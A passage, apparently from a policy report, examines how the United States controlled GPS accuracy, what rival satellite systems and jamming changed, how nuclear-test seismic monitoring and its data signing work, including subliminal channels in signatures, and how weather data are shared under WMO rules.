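The military kept an encrypted, more precise service and built in a way to degrade the public one. It first called this accuracy denial, then renamed it Selective Availability when civil use grew in the late 1980s, according to the trade magazine Aviation Today. The feature added a small, constantly shifting error to the timing of each satellite's signal, which authorized military receivers could remove. The error had to differ between satellites because a receiver would have corrected for an identical error on all of them as if it were a fault in its own clock, the *b* in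 the equation, and still found the right position. With different errors, the calculated position wandered up to 100 metres from the true one, and occasionally further.

Civil engineers soon found a way round this. They put a receiver at an exactly surveyed point, so they knew its true distance from each satellite. If one satellite's signal made that distance appear 60 metres too long, the station broadcast a correction, and every suitably equipped receiver in the area subtracted 60 metres from its own measured distance to that satellite. This worked because the error was in the satellite's signal, so it was the same for all receivers nearby. The US Coast Guard ran a network of such stations for shipping, with an accuracy of 1 to 3 metres, so one part of the US government was correcting errors that another part had introduced.

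By the late 1990s, Selective Availability did little to stop a well-equipped adversary and mostly inconvenienced people with simple receivers. The White House fact sheet *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) gives the example of a car navigation system that could not determine which of two parallel highways the car was on.

The error ended at midnight on 1 May 2000, and civil accuracy improved to between 10 and 20 metres. Clinton explained the decision in his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000). In March 1996 he had promised to end the practice by 2006 to encourage civilian use and private investment. The defence secretary now recommended ending it immediately. Threat assessments had concluded that the effect on national security would be minimal, and the military had shown that it could deny the signal in one region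 instead. The White House expected the market for GPS applications to grow from $8 billion to more than $16 billion within three years. By 2014 the satellite navigation industry as a whole was worth $82.4 billion, by Wilson's figures, and American companies had held the largest share in 2012, at 31 percent.

Few people had expected the change before about 2003, and the timing led to rumours. Aviation Today listed several, including that the change was meant to help Vice President Al Gore's election campaign, or to persuade European officials that they did not need Galileo, their planned satellite system, which went ahead anyway. The Galileo rumour is plausible, since a government that wants the world to adopt its signal has reason to discourage rivals. But the magazine treated it as gossip and suggested that the military no longer needed the feature. Clinton's account of the threat assessments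 supports that explanation.

### What the United States gave up, and what it kept

| Date | Step | What it committed the US to | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | Clinton sets a deadline | Ending Selective Availability by 2006 | Using it until then |
| May 2000 | Clinton switches it off | Full civil accuracy worldwide, at once | Switching it back on; denying the signal in one region |
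| September 2001 | Officials issue a notice after the attacks of 11 September | A repeated statement that the US had no intent to use it again | Presidential and military authority over the whole system |
| March 2003 | Officials issue a statement as the Iraq war begins | Leaving civil users outside the war zone undisturbed | Preventing hostile use inside the war zone |
| September 2007 | The government decides to buy its next satellites without the feature | Having no such feature on the new satellites | Regional denial; use of the feature on older satellites |

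For seven years, the world had only a statement of intent. Aviation Today reported in 2000 that the Pentagon was understood to have kept the right to turn Selective Availability back on. Industry groups objected because they would have to keep building complicated correction software into aviation equipment and could not test it properly without a degraded signal. Notices from 2001 and 2003, reproduced on the US government page *Special Notices Regarding GPS Selective Availability*, repeated the promise but did not make it harder to break.

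The 2007 decision removed Selective Availability from the design of GPS III satellites. The Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites* says that this made the policy of 2000 permanent, which slightly overstates it, because satellites of earlier designs stayed in service. But a later president who wanted the feature back would need new satellites designed and launched, which takes years. In Clayton and colleagues' model, this kind of binding commitment benefits whoever makes it. The government evidently wanted foreigners to hear about the decision, since another official page, *Selective Availability*, lists an announcement by the secretary of transportation to the assembly of the UN's civil aviation agency.

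None of these steps affected regional denial, which is the more usable weapon. Selective Availability hurt American drivers and airlines as much as anyone else, and the harm to them grew with every new use of GPS. A complete shutdown would be far worse. Sewall and colleagues cite a US government estimate that losing GPS could cost the country up to $1 billion a day, so a threat to switch it off worldwide is hard to believe. Jamming the civil signal over one battlefield does the United States very little harm, provided its own forces can keep using a separate signal.

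### The Yinhe, the Taiwan Strait and Kargil

People in China and India have accused the United States of using GPS against them on three occasions, all before May 2000. Selective Availability was then on everywhere, and when American officials ended it, they said it could not be applied to a single region. A Chinese or Indian navigator whose position was off by 100 metres was therefore getting the same signal as civilians in the United States. For any of the accusations to be true, the United States must have done something more, such as jamming the signal locally.

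In 1993, American officials said that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US Navy ships and aircraft followed it in the Persian Gulf for weeks, and a search then found none of the chemicals. In the *South China Morning Post* article *After 30 years, China's BeiDou is a GPS rival*, Chen states as fact that the United States jammed the ship's GPS and left it stranded. The Chinese government had every reason to raise any jamming at the time. It demanded an apology and $13 million, and according to the Los Angeles Times article *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*, it complained of heavy political and economic losses and called the United States a "self-styled world cop". That detailed article does not mention navigation. The warships were close enough to jam the signal, so jamming was physically possible, but the public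 evidence for it is very thin.

China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in March 1996, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. The claim that GPS played a part comes from one retired senior officer, whom Chan quoted without naming in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, a November 2009 article in the *South China Morning Post*. The officer said that the first missile hit its target but that "we lost track of the second and the third".

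The claim has become firmer as others have repeated it. Wilson attributes it to a retired general and calls the cause "an unexpected disruption to GPS", while Sewall and colleagues say "alleged disruption". Goward, who heads an American foundation that campaigns for back-ups to GPS, writes in *GPS & China's "Unforgettable Humiliation"* (2023) that "China said" the United States had altered or denied the signal. All these versions come from the same anonymous officer.

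The 2009 article also wrongly attributes the crisis to a proposal by Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, for "state-to-state" relations with the mainland, which he did not make until 1999. *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* (2000), an article in *International Security*, traces the crisis to Lee's visit to Cornell University in June 1995. The mistake does not disprove the officer's story, but it shows that the officer or the reporter was careless about the events. The ordinary 100-metre error would not make anyone lose a missile, but deliberate jamming, a faulty receiver or a failure in the missile itself could have. Jamming strong enough to cover the area might also have affected ships and airliners around Taiwan, and none of these accounts mentions that.

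In 1999, India and Pakistan fought over the mountains around Kargil, in Kashmir. Many Indian publications say that the United States refused India GPS data during the fighting, but they disagree about what was refused. ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* describes a denial of GPS access that would have revealed where the Pakistani army was. GPS cannot do this, because a receiver calculates only its own position. Finding enemy soldiers takes satellite photographs or other intelligence, and a refusal to share those would be a different event. Drishti IAS, an Indian exam-coaching company, says that the United States used Selective Availability to degrade accuracy for the Indian military, but Selective Availability degraded the signal for all civil users worldwide.

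Lele (2016), a researcher at India's main defence institute, found no official public information about a denial, only a few references in the media. Chauhan's interview with a retired Indian air vice marshal who had been a commander in the region, published in *GPS FIXED IN FIGHTER AIRCRAFT FOR 1ST TIME IN KARGIL WAR*, is evidence against one. If Indian crews were fitting GPS to their fighters during the war, the civil signal over Kargil was presumably working. Most plausibly, India asked for the encrypted military signal, or for intelligence, and the United States refused, but nobody seems to have produced a document that settles it.

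The stories affected policy despite these doubts. The Chinese officer said that the missile failure led China's military to decide to build its own global system "no matter how huge the cost". The BeiDou programme began in 1994, and by Wilson's account the military had worried about foreign navigation signals since the mid-1980s, so the failure cannot be the whole explanation. It could still have turned a modest regional project into a global one. The link is weaker in India. ThePrint says that the refusal prompted the government to press for a national system, but Lele dates the start of work to around 2010, more than ten years after Kargil. Goward has also used the story to argue that the United States should spend more on protecting its own navigation.

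The United States had openly built a way to degrade the civil GPS signal and had left it running for years. That gave a military planner in Beijing or New Delhi enough reason to want a substitute, even without knowing what had happened to the missiles.

### Galileo, BeiDou and the other substitutes

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite of GLONASS, its own navigation system, in 1982. Russia completed global coverage in 1996, let the system fall into disrepair, and restored it in 2011. A country that builds a substitute for GPS has to keep paying for its upkeep to stay protected.

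European governments wanted Galileo to be a civilian system that Washington could not switch off. The United States objected because it was designing a new encrypted signal for its own forces and meant to jam the civil signals around it in wartime. The Europeans planned to put some of Galileo's signals in the same part of the radio spectrum, so jamming them would also have jammed the American military signal. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers to warn them about the overlap.

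The two sides settled the dispute in an agreement signed in Ireland on 26 June 2004. Europe accepted signal designs that stayed clear of the American military signal, and both sides agreed to use a common design for a future civil signal, so that one cheap receiver could use both systems. Europe kept its satellites, including an encrypted signal that Sewall and colleagues describe as reserved for the police and emergency services of member states. The United States kept its ability to jam Galileo in a war zone without also jamming the signal its own troops use. Galileo therefore protects Europeans if the United States degrades or shuts down GPS, but much less against a nearby American jammer.

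China accepted an invitation to join Galileo in 2003, but the Europeans later shut it out, partly for security reasons. Its own system, BeiDou, covered mainland China from 2000, the Asia-Pacific region from 2012 and the whole world from 2020. Wilson reports spending of $2.57 billion up to 2012 and plans for a further $6.41 billion to $8.02 billion by 2020, or $9 billion to $10.6 billion in all. In the min(*L*, *S*) formula, this is a small *S* for a government that fears it could lose a war over Taiwan if its missiles could not find their targets. China also wanted a commercial industry and international prestige, so fear of the United States explains only part of the spending.

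NavIC, India's regional system, launched its first satellite in July 2013 and has struggled since. According to ThePrint, a minister told parliament that only four of its 11 satellites could provide positions, the minimum a receiver needs. Another satellite's atomic clock failed in 2026. According to The Space Review, India's brief conflict with Pakistan in May 2025 exposed the system's limits, and China supplies Pakistan with military-grade BeiDou signals. India therefore still lacks a dependable substitute for GPS.

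Civilians have gained the most from this competition, at almost no cost. A receiver needs mainly extra software to use several systems. Wilson cites a 2015 European survey in which almost 60 percent of the models on sale could use at least two. A user can also switch systems alone, while a bank leaving SWIFT would have to persuade others to switch too. If one government degraded its signal today, many phones could rely on the other systems.

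However, BeiDou could create a new dependence. Unlike GPS, it offers two-way messaging, and a device that transmits to a satellite can reveal its location. Sewall and colleagues warn that China might use this feature, and the ground equipment it exports with BeiDou, to watch or disrupt users abroad, but they acknowledge that their analysis of specific threats is speculative. Wilson is less worried. Industry experts told him that phone makers would probably leave out messaging to save money, and he sees no inherent risk in just receiving the signal.

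### Jamming and Iran's turn to BeiDou

Anyone with a suitable transmitter can deny GPS to people nearby, without any legal power over the satellites. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and a signal weakens with the square of the distance. A jammer 20 kilometres from a ship is 1,000 times closer than a satellite, so the ship receives a million times as much power from it per watt transmitted, other things being equal. A more skilful attacker can imitate the satellites' signals to make a receiver calculate a false position, a technique known as spoofing. Sewall and colleagues list several cases of interference, including North Korea's repeated jamming of South Korea between 2010 and 2016 and reported Russian spoofing in Ukraine and Syria.

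Navigation signals failed across Iran during its 12-day war with Israel in June 2025. On 13 July a deputy communications minister, Ehsan Chitsaz, said that the enemy's use of GPS had led Iran to look for "alternative options such as BeiDou". *Adversary Entente Task Force Update, August 6, 2025* (Campa, Hird and colleagues, 2025) reports that he also confirmed that Iran had jammed GPS on its own territory for military reasons. Iran therefore caused at least some of the disruption itself, and switching to another satellite system would not have prevented that part.

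In March 2026, while Iran was again at war with the United States and Israel, Al Jazeera reported that Iran was probably using BeiDou to aim its missiles and drones. It quoted a former head of French foreign intelligence, who inferred this from Iran's improved accuracy, and a military analyst, who called BeiDou's military signal "essentially unjammable". Iran may well be using BeiDou, since the open signal is free to everyone, but the improved accuracy could also come from better missiles or better intelligence.

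The claim about jamming is much weaker. Todd Humphreys, who studies navigation signals at the University of Texas at Austin, disputed it in RNT Foundation's *Bogus claim in Al Jazeera* (2026), a post by the group that Goward heads. Al Jazeera had emphasized BeiDou's 45 satellites, but Humphreys answered that having more satellites gives little protection against jamming and that their extra signals slightly interfere with one another. He also doubted that BeiDou had any "magical remedy" for spoofing, and said he would be surprised if China had given Iran the codes for its military signal. He acknowledged that he has no inside knowledge of that signal, but his main argument rests on physics. Encryption makes a signal hard to forge but does not stop a stronger transmitter from drowning it out. A receiver that can use several frequencies is harder to jam, so the exaggerated claim may have some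 basis.

Iran has since become a prominent jammer itself. International Business Times' *Iran's Space Capabilities Are Growing, With U.S. Forces Facing 'Jamming'* (2026) cites a Pentagon document that concludes Iran has expanded its ability to jam GPS. Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) reports that by November 2026 jamming around the Strait of Hormuz was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day. Switching to Galileo or BeiDou helps these ships only a little, because the main civil signals of all three systems now share a frequency. Shipping companies have instead begun to retrain their crews in traditional navigation. Along its eastern coast, China also maintains Loran-C, an older network of powerful ground transmitters, as a fallback for ships when satellite signals fail.

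## Seismic stations between earthquake science and nuclear-test monitoring

Underground nuclear explosions and earthquakes both shake the ground, so earthquake science and arms control have shared instruments since the early 1960s. Seismic stations in many countries send readings to a common centre, whereas GPS satellites send data to everyone and collect none. Each host government can switch off the stations on its own soil. The main danger is therefore that governments will withhold data, since the centre has little it could deny them.

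### From a research network to a treaty system

In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to design a way of policing a ban on nuclear tests. They proposed 160 to 170 stations on land, including some inside the Soviet Union and the United States. By 1959 the two governments were arguing over how to detect small underground explosions. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth says in *Physics Today* that this dispute is why they settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not ban underground tests.

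Distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union mattered as much as seismology. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes an American view that promises to disarm meant nothing without controls, and a Soviet view that inspection without disarmament amounted to espionage. Weapons inspections in Iraq later gave the Soviet fear of espionage some substance. Before the 1963 treaty, the Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year and three sealed automatic seismic stations on its soil, but the United States wanted at least seven inspections.

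The US Defense Department had meanwhile begun paying for better seismology. Its research agency funded the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which had about 120 stations in some 60 countries by the late 1960s. Universities and observatories received identical instruments, ran them, and lent their paper records to the United States for copying onto film. Any researcher could then buy copies cheaply. The military purpose was openly known, but the hosts gained equipment and access to one another's records, and earthquake scientists used the data to help establish plate tectonics. The Soviet Union and China, whose tests the United States most wanted to detect, hosted no stations.

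Sweden proposed a more inclusive arrangement, and in 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. The group, made up of government seismologists from East and West, could not negotiate a test ban but could practise monitoring one. In its first large trial, in 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries exchanged short summaries of the signals they recorded, using the communications network of the world's weather services. In a second trial, in 1991, participants exchanged full recordings. The third trial began in 1995 with a prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, and grew into the present system. The data centre later moved to Vienna, outside American jurisdiction.

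Formal treaty talks began in January 1994. According to Hall's *30 years later* (2026), they ended on 9 August 1996 without the unanimity the conference required. India had objected, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September. It opened for signature two weeks later.

### How readings reach Vienna and who may see them

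The treaty provides for an International Monitoring System of 337 facilities and lists them in an annex, so no single government can choose where the stations go.

| Type | Facilities planned | What they measure | When data go to Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Vibrations in the ground | Continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Vibrations in the ground | When the data centre asks |
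| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans | Continuously |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound in the air | Continuously |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles, and at 40 stations also xenon gas | Daily |
| Laboratories | 16 | Samples from the radionuclide stations | After each analysis |

By February 2026, 307 of these facilities were certified and operating, according to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO, 2026). In July the organization repaired part of a hydroacoustic station in the Indian Ocean. According to its announcement, *HA08 North repaired* (2026), the repair gave the system full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time.

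The primary seismic stations provide the first alert. They send their readings to Vienna over a dedicated communications network, mostly by satellite, and at least 97 percent must arrive within five minutes. Software locates each event by comparing arrival times at different stations, then requests data on the same event from nearby auxiliary stations. Analysts review the results. Seismic and sound waves can show that there was an explosion, but only radioactive particles or gases can prove that it was nuclear, and those may take days or weeks to drift to a station, if they escape from the ground at all.

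Every government that has signed the treaty can receive the raw readings and the centre's analysis. The centre may not declare that an event was a nuclear test, because the treaty leaves that judgement to the member states. Outside scientists can apply for access to the data, and many host institutions also publish their own stations' seismic readings. The panopticon effect is therefore very weak. The US Treasury reads SWIFT messages that most governments never see, but the United States, China and all other signatories can receive a seismic reading from Kazakhstan on the same terms.

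The treaty's rules also make capture difficult (CTBTO, 2023). Staff may not take instructions from any government. The Executive Council will have 51 members drawn from six regions, none with more than ten seats. It will need a two-thirds majority for most decisions of substance. States may use information they receive in confidence only for purposes connected with the treaty. Members cannot expel a state, but they can suspend its rights if it breaks the treaty and refuses to correct the breach.

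The data acquired uses beyond test-ban monitoring, but each step needed the members' approval and most of them gained from it. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, governments asked why readings that could have helped with warnings were going only to test-ban monitors. The organization began trial transmissions to warning centres in 2005, and its members approved permanent agreements in November 2006. It now supplies about 20 tsunami warning centres. Supplying them also gave governments a reason to keep stations running even while the treaty was stalled.

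Other uses of the data can reveal information that militaries may want to keep secret. In November 2017, two hydroacoustic stations recorded a sound from near the last known position of the *San Juan*, a missing Argentine submarine. The recordings helped searchers, but they also showed that a network built to detect nuclear explosions can detect naval accidents.

### Trusting a sensor on a rival's soil

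Suppose the United States places a seismometer in the Soviet Union. If the device sends unencrypted readings, Soviet officials could replace them with a recording of a quiet day. Encrypting the readings would prevent forgery, but the officials could not tell whether the device was also reporting on a nearby missile base. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, spent years trying to satisfy both sides.

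His solution, authentication without secrecy, uses a pair of mathematically related keys. The owner seals the encryption key inside the instrument and gives the host the decryption key in advance. The host decrypts each message, checks that it contains only seismic readings, and forwards it. The host cannot create a convincing false message without the sealed key.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which each message is a 48-bit reading followed by 16 zeros, and the instrument encrypts all 64 bits together. Only 2⁴⁸ of the 2⁶⁴ possible encrypted messages decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros, so a host who substitutes one at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of fooling the owner.

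Simmons then found that the owner could cheat too. Suppose the instrument secretly holds two encryption keys, and a message encrypted with either one decrypts to the same reading. The instrument uses key A to send a hidden 0 and key B to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the message, sees the reading it expected, and passes the message on. The owner works out which key the instrument used and learns the hidden bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. In this version, each hidden bit removes one bit of protection against forgery. With two keys, the owner would accept 2⁴⁹ encrypted messages, so the host's chance of a successful forgery doubles to 1 in 32,768.

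Simmons discovered subliminal channels while studying missiles, not earthquakes. According to his *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), the United States was considering a scheme in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The scheme's reports needed signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge, but those signatures could carry hidden bits. Ten bits have 1,024 possible values, enough to identify one silo in 1,000. The United States never used the scheme. Simmons attributed this to its cost, not to the flaw he had found, according to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018).

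Digital signatures made the problem worse. A signature leaves the reading in plain form and adds numbers that only someone with a secret key could have calculated. Many schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, and a dishonest signer can put a message there instead. Simmons demonstrated this with a scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal. Everyone knows a prime number *p*, a base *ω* and a public key *k* = *ω*ᵘ mod *p*, where "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. Only the signer knows *u*. To sign a reading *m*, the signer picks a random *r*, calculates *x* = *ω*ʳ mod *p*, and finds the *y* that satisfies

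*m* = *ux* + *ry* mod (*p* − 1)

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). Anyone can check it by confirming that *ω*ᵐ and *k*ˣ*x*ʸ leave the same remainder when divided by *p*.

Here is how the trick works with small numbers. Let *p* = 23, *ω* = 5 and *u* = 3, which makes *k* = 10. The instrument has to sign the reading 8. It should choose *r* at random, but it uses the hidden message, 9, and gets *x* = 11 and *y* = 7. The host finds that both sides of the check leave a remainder of 16, so the signature is valid. The owner, who knows *u*, solves 8 = 3 × 11 + 7*r* mod 22 and recovers *r* = 9. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the host cannot recover *u* or *r* and sees only a genuine reading with a valid signature.

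Simmons reported that by 1998 each signature in popular schemes could carry a couple of hundred hidden bits. An instrument that signed its data every ten seconds could leak about 1.7 million bits a day, enough for more than 30,000 words of text.

Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed a defence in which the host helps to choose the random number used in each signature. The instrument first commits to a sealed number that it cannot change later. The host then picks another, and the instrument must use the product of the two. Neither side controls the result, so the instrument cannot hide a message in it. This takes several exchanges for each signature, and the instrument can still signal in other ways, such as by sending messages slightly early or late.

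Neutral parties also can't be sure a signed reading is real, because an owner who knows the signing key could forge a suspicious one and accuse the host of testing. Simmons's 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, proposes that each party contribute one authentication system to a chain. A forger would then need every party's help, and each party would need to trust only its own part.

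### Signatures in the working system

The treaty's monitoring system differs from the case Simmons began with because institutions in the host countries run most of the stations, so the more likely fraud is a government altering readings from stations on its own territory. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), Draelos recommended that stations sign their data, operators sign the commands they send to stations, and sensors have protection against tampering.

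The system adopted much of this. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes a security device at each station that generates the secret key. The data centre and member states check the signatures with the matching public key, and the centre ignores data with invalid signatures when it looks for events. A switch on the equipment vault reports any intrusion. Analysts also compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. Signing remains in use, and in April 2026 the organization ran a course for the staff who manage station keys.

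The stations sign their data using a standard called ECDSA, a variant of the US government's Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA). Simmons showed in *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993) that DSA signatures can carry hidden messages, and ECDSA has the same weakness because it also uses a random number for each signature. This matters less when the host country runs the station, since its government has easier ways to send secrets abroad.

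A signature proves that nobody changed a reading after the instrument signed it, but not that the instrument measured the right thing. Someone could, for example, feed clean air into a radionuclide station. Comparing readings with those from neighbouring stations offers some protection against this, though neither signatures nor comparisons can make a station transmit its data.

### Stations that fall silent

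The treaty would require its members to send data, but it is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, Russia has withdrawn its ratification, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. Until the treaty takes effect, a preparatory commission runs the system and governments send data voluntarily. Under general treaty law, states should not defeat the purpose of a treaty they have signed, but that is a weak basis for demanding any particular day's readings.

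Four Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data in August 2019 after an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. The explosion, on 8 August, killed at least five people and released radioactivity. US officials later said that Russia had been recovering a nuclear-powered missile. The stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped transmitting on 10 August, and those at Bilibino and Zalesovo followed on 13 August. The operators reported communication problems. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that sending such data was voluntary and that the accident did not concern the organization.

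Chance alone is a poor explanation. The system's standards allow a radionuclide station 15 days of downtime a year. If each of Russia's eight stations failed independently at that rate, at least four would be down together on only about one day in 6,000. A shared communications fault could have stopped several at once, but the timing and Ryabkov's defence make deliberate withholding more likely.

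The outage concealed little. Foreign seismic and infrasound stations had recorded the explosion, and a Norwegian station found traces of radioactive iodine, although Norway could not establish where they came from. At least two of the Russian stations resumed within about ten days and began sending their stored readings. On 26 August, Russia's weather service published a list of radioactive isotopes found in the area, which pointed to a reactor. Russia gained a delay, and perhaps some uncertainty over exactly what had burned.

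The evidence against China is weaker. In 2020 the US State Department accused China of blocking data from its monitoring stations and linked this to activity at Lop Nur, its former test site. According to the treaty organization, China's five certified stations stopped sending data in 2018, when their testing phase ended, and resumed in August 2019, after the operators signed new contracts. This explains the gap but not why the contracts took so long, and a government can withhold data by negotiating slowly.

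Russia withdrew its ratification on 2 November 2023, saying that it was matching the United States, which has never ratified. The withdrawal brought the number of missing ratifications to nine but did not end any duty to transmit data, because no such duty was in force. Russia remained a signatory and said it would keep its stations running. It is assigned 32 of the system's facilities, almost a tenth of the total, so a lasting shutdown would leave a large gap, especially in radionuclide coverage of northern Asia. Seismic coverage would suffer less because stations in Norway, Kazakhstan and Mongolia can record events inside Russia.

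Governments can also weaken the system by not paying for it. States share the treaty's costs according to the United Nations scale, and a state that owes two full years' contributions loses its vote. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, August 2026) reported that funding problems threatened the monitoring. A large contributor that stopped paying would weaken stations everywhere, so withholding payment is a less targeted form of pressure than switching off its own stations.

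### From North Korea's tests to the dispute over June 2020

North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the system detected all of them. More than 20 seismic stations recorded the first, on 9 October 2006, although the test was very small and the network was far from complete. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected xenon, probably from that test. The 2009 test was recorded at 61 seismic stations, and the February 2013 test at 94.

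North Korea announced these tests itself, so there was little dispute for the data to settle. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on 14 October 2006, before the xenon had reached Canada. The detections showed that the instruments worked, but they showed little about whether governments would accept shared data as evidence against an accused state.

The 2026 dispute was harder. On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* notes that he raised President Trump's announcement about American nuclear testing just before making the accusation. On 17 February, his colleague Christopher Yeaw gave the event a magnitude of 2.75. China denied the accusation, and its embassy in Washington, quoted by NDTV, called it political manipulation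 meant to create a pretext for American tests.

Robert Floyd, the organization's head, said on 6 February that the system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this. On 17 February, he said that it had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but that those data alone were not enough to determine their cause with confidence. He added that the system can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that these events were far smaller. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a comment from a Japanese foreign-policy institute, quotes both statements. They are consistent given that threshold, but without it the first was easy to misread as a finding that China had not carried out a test.

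A rough calculation shows how small the events were. For underground tests in hard rock, seismologists often use the relation

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

where *Y* is the yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT. A magnitude of 2.75 gives about 5 tonnes. DiNanno said that China had muffled the blast by "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large cavity so that less of its energy enters the rock. In the best conditions this can weaken the signal about 70 times, which would raise the possible yield to nearly 400 tonnes. The formula comes from much larger tests, so neither figure is exact. But a small earthquake, a conventional explosion and a muffled nuclear one could all produce a signal of this size.

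The location is also uncertain. The signal was recorded at PS23, a station in Kazakhstan roughly 870 kilometres away. A single station estimates distance from the time between the arrival of fast and slow seismic waves, and direction from the order in which the waves reach its sensors. At that range, an error of 3 degrees in direction shifts the estimated location by about 45 kilometres. The coordinates Floyd gave for the two events are 59 kilometres apart, so either there were two separate sources or the estimates are imprecise. Benjamin Dando, a seismologist at the Norwegian monitoring institute NORSAR, told NPR, in a report carried by Connecticut Public (2026), that the evidence was not conclusive and that a natural event was still possible.

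The seismic data do not establish the American charge, but it may still be true, and the United States may have intelligence it has not published. Because the readings were shared, Floyd and outside experts could publicly test a powerful government's claims about them, and they did so within days. For the older accusations about GPS jamming, nobody had comparable records to check.

The dispute also exposed a gap between what the treaty bans and what its monitoring system can verify. The CTBTO's advisory group stressed that the ban covers every nuclear test explosion, however small (CTBTO, 2019). But if one government accuses another of a test below about 500 tonnes, the monitoring system can neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

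The treaty's remedy for such cases is an on-site inspection, which needs 30 of the Executive Council's 51 votes and becomes available only when the treaty enters into force. Inspectors would have to arrive quickly, because the xenon isotope they would most want to find loses half its radioactivity every five days. The inspection area may extend no more than 50 kilometres in any direction, so it could not include both locations from 2020. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia. Floyd told Kommersant, in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), that Russians were among them.

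## Weather data exchange and its reserved exceptions

Weather readings, like seismic ones, come mostly from stations that the host government can switch off. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency with 193 member states and territories, coordinates the exchange. WMO says free sharing has been its bedrock since it was founded more than 70 years ago, but several governments have reserved the right to make exceptions, mostly for war.

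### Why forecasters need observations from abroad

A computer forecast starts from an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment, including temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at many heights. The computer then calculates how the air will move and change. Weather systems can cross a continent in a few days, and any error in the starting estimate moves with them. Local readings help a lot in predicting the next few hours, but a forecast for next week needs data from most of the globe.

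Each national weather service takes readings at agreed hours and sends them in a standard code over a shared network. About 800 stations also launch balloons carrying small instrument packages called radiosondes, many of them at midnight and noon Greenwich time. A few large centres add data from satellites, ships and aircraft, run global models, and send the results back to the national services. A country with a handful of stations therefore receives forecasts it could not produce alone.

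A Russian budget cut showed how much one country's data can matter. In January 2015, Russia, which had 111 balloon stations, more than any other country, reduced its launches from two a day to one. *Global radiosonde network under pressure* (Ingleby, Rodwell and Isaksen, 2016) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, measured the effect. ECMWF ran its forecasts for the winter of 2013–14, when Russia was still launching twice a day, once with all the Russian reports and once without those that the new schedule would have eliminated.

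Without the reports, errors in two-day forecasts over Russia were 4 to 10 percent larger. The measure was the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 kilometres up, which forecasters use to follow large-scale weather patterns. The errors moved east, reaching the North Pacific by the second day. By the fifth, they affected the jet stream, the band of fast wind that steers weather around the hemisphere. Averaged over the northern hemisphere, the loss cancelled about half a year of progress in forecasting. Few aircraft report from over Russia, and satellites could not fill the gap in winter because snow and ice make their readings of the lower atmosphere hard to interpret.

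ECMWF presented these results to Roshydromet, the Russian weather service, which restored the second launch in April 2015.

### What members must share and what they may hold back

By the early 1990s, several European governments expected their weather services to earn money by selling data and forecasts. The United States gave its data away, so a private company could collect European observations free through the American service and use them to compete with the European services in their own markets. The Europeans threatened to share less. They were objecting to what this report calls purpose expansion, because they had supplied the data for public forecasting and private companies were making money from it.

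WMO members settled the dispute in 1995 with Resolution 40, which divided the data into two classes. In 2021 they replaced it with a unified policy that keeps both classes but renames them.

| | Resolution 40 (1995) | Unified data policy (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Members "shall" share | Essential data, such as six-hourly surface readings, balloon, ship and aircraft reports, and severe weather warnings | Core data, such as observations from a new global basic network and the output of designated global models |
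| Members "should" share | Additional data | Recommended data |
| Conditions a member may set | Limits on commercial re-export of additional data | Conditions on the use of recommended data, which the policy urges it to disclose |
| Fields covered | Weather and climate | The same, plus water, atmospheric composition, ice, oceans and space weather |
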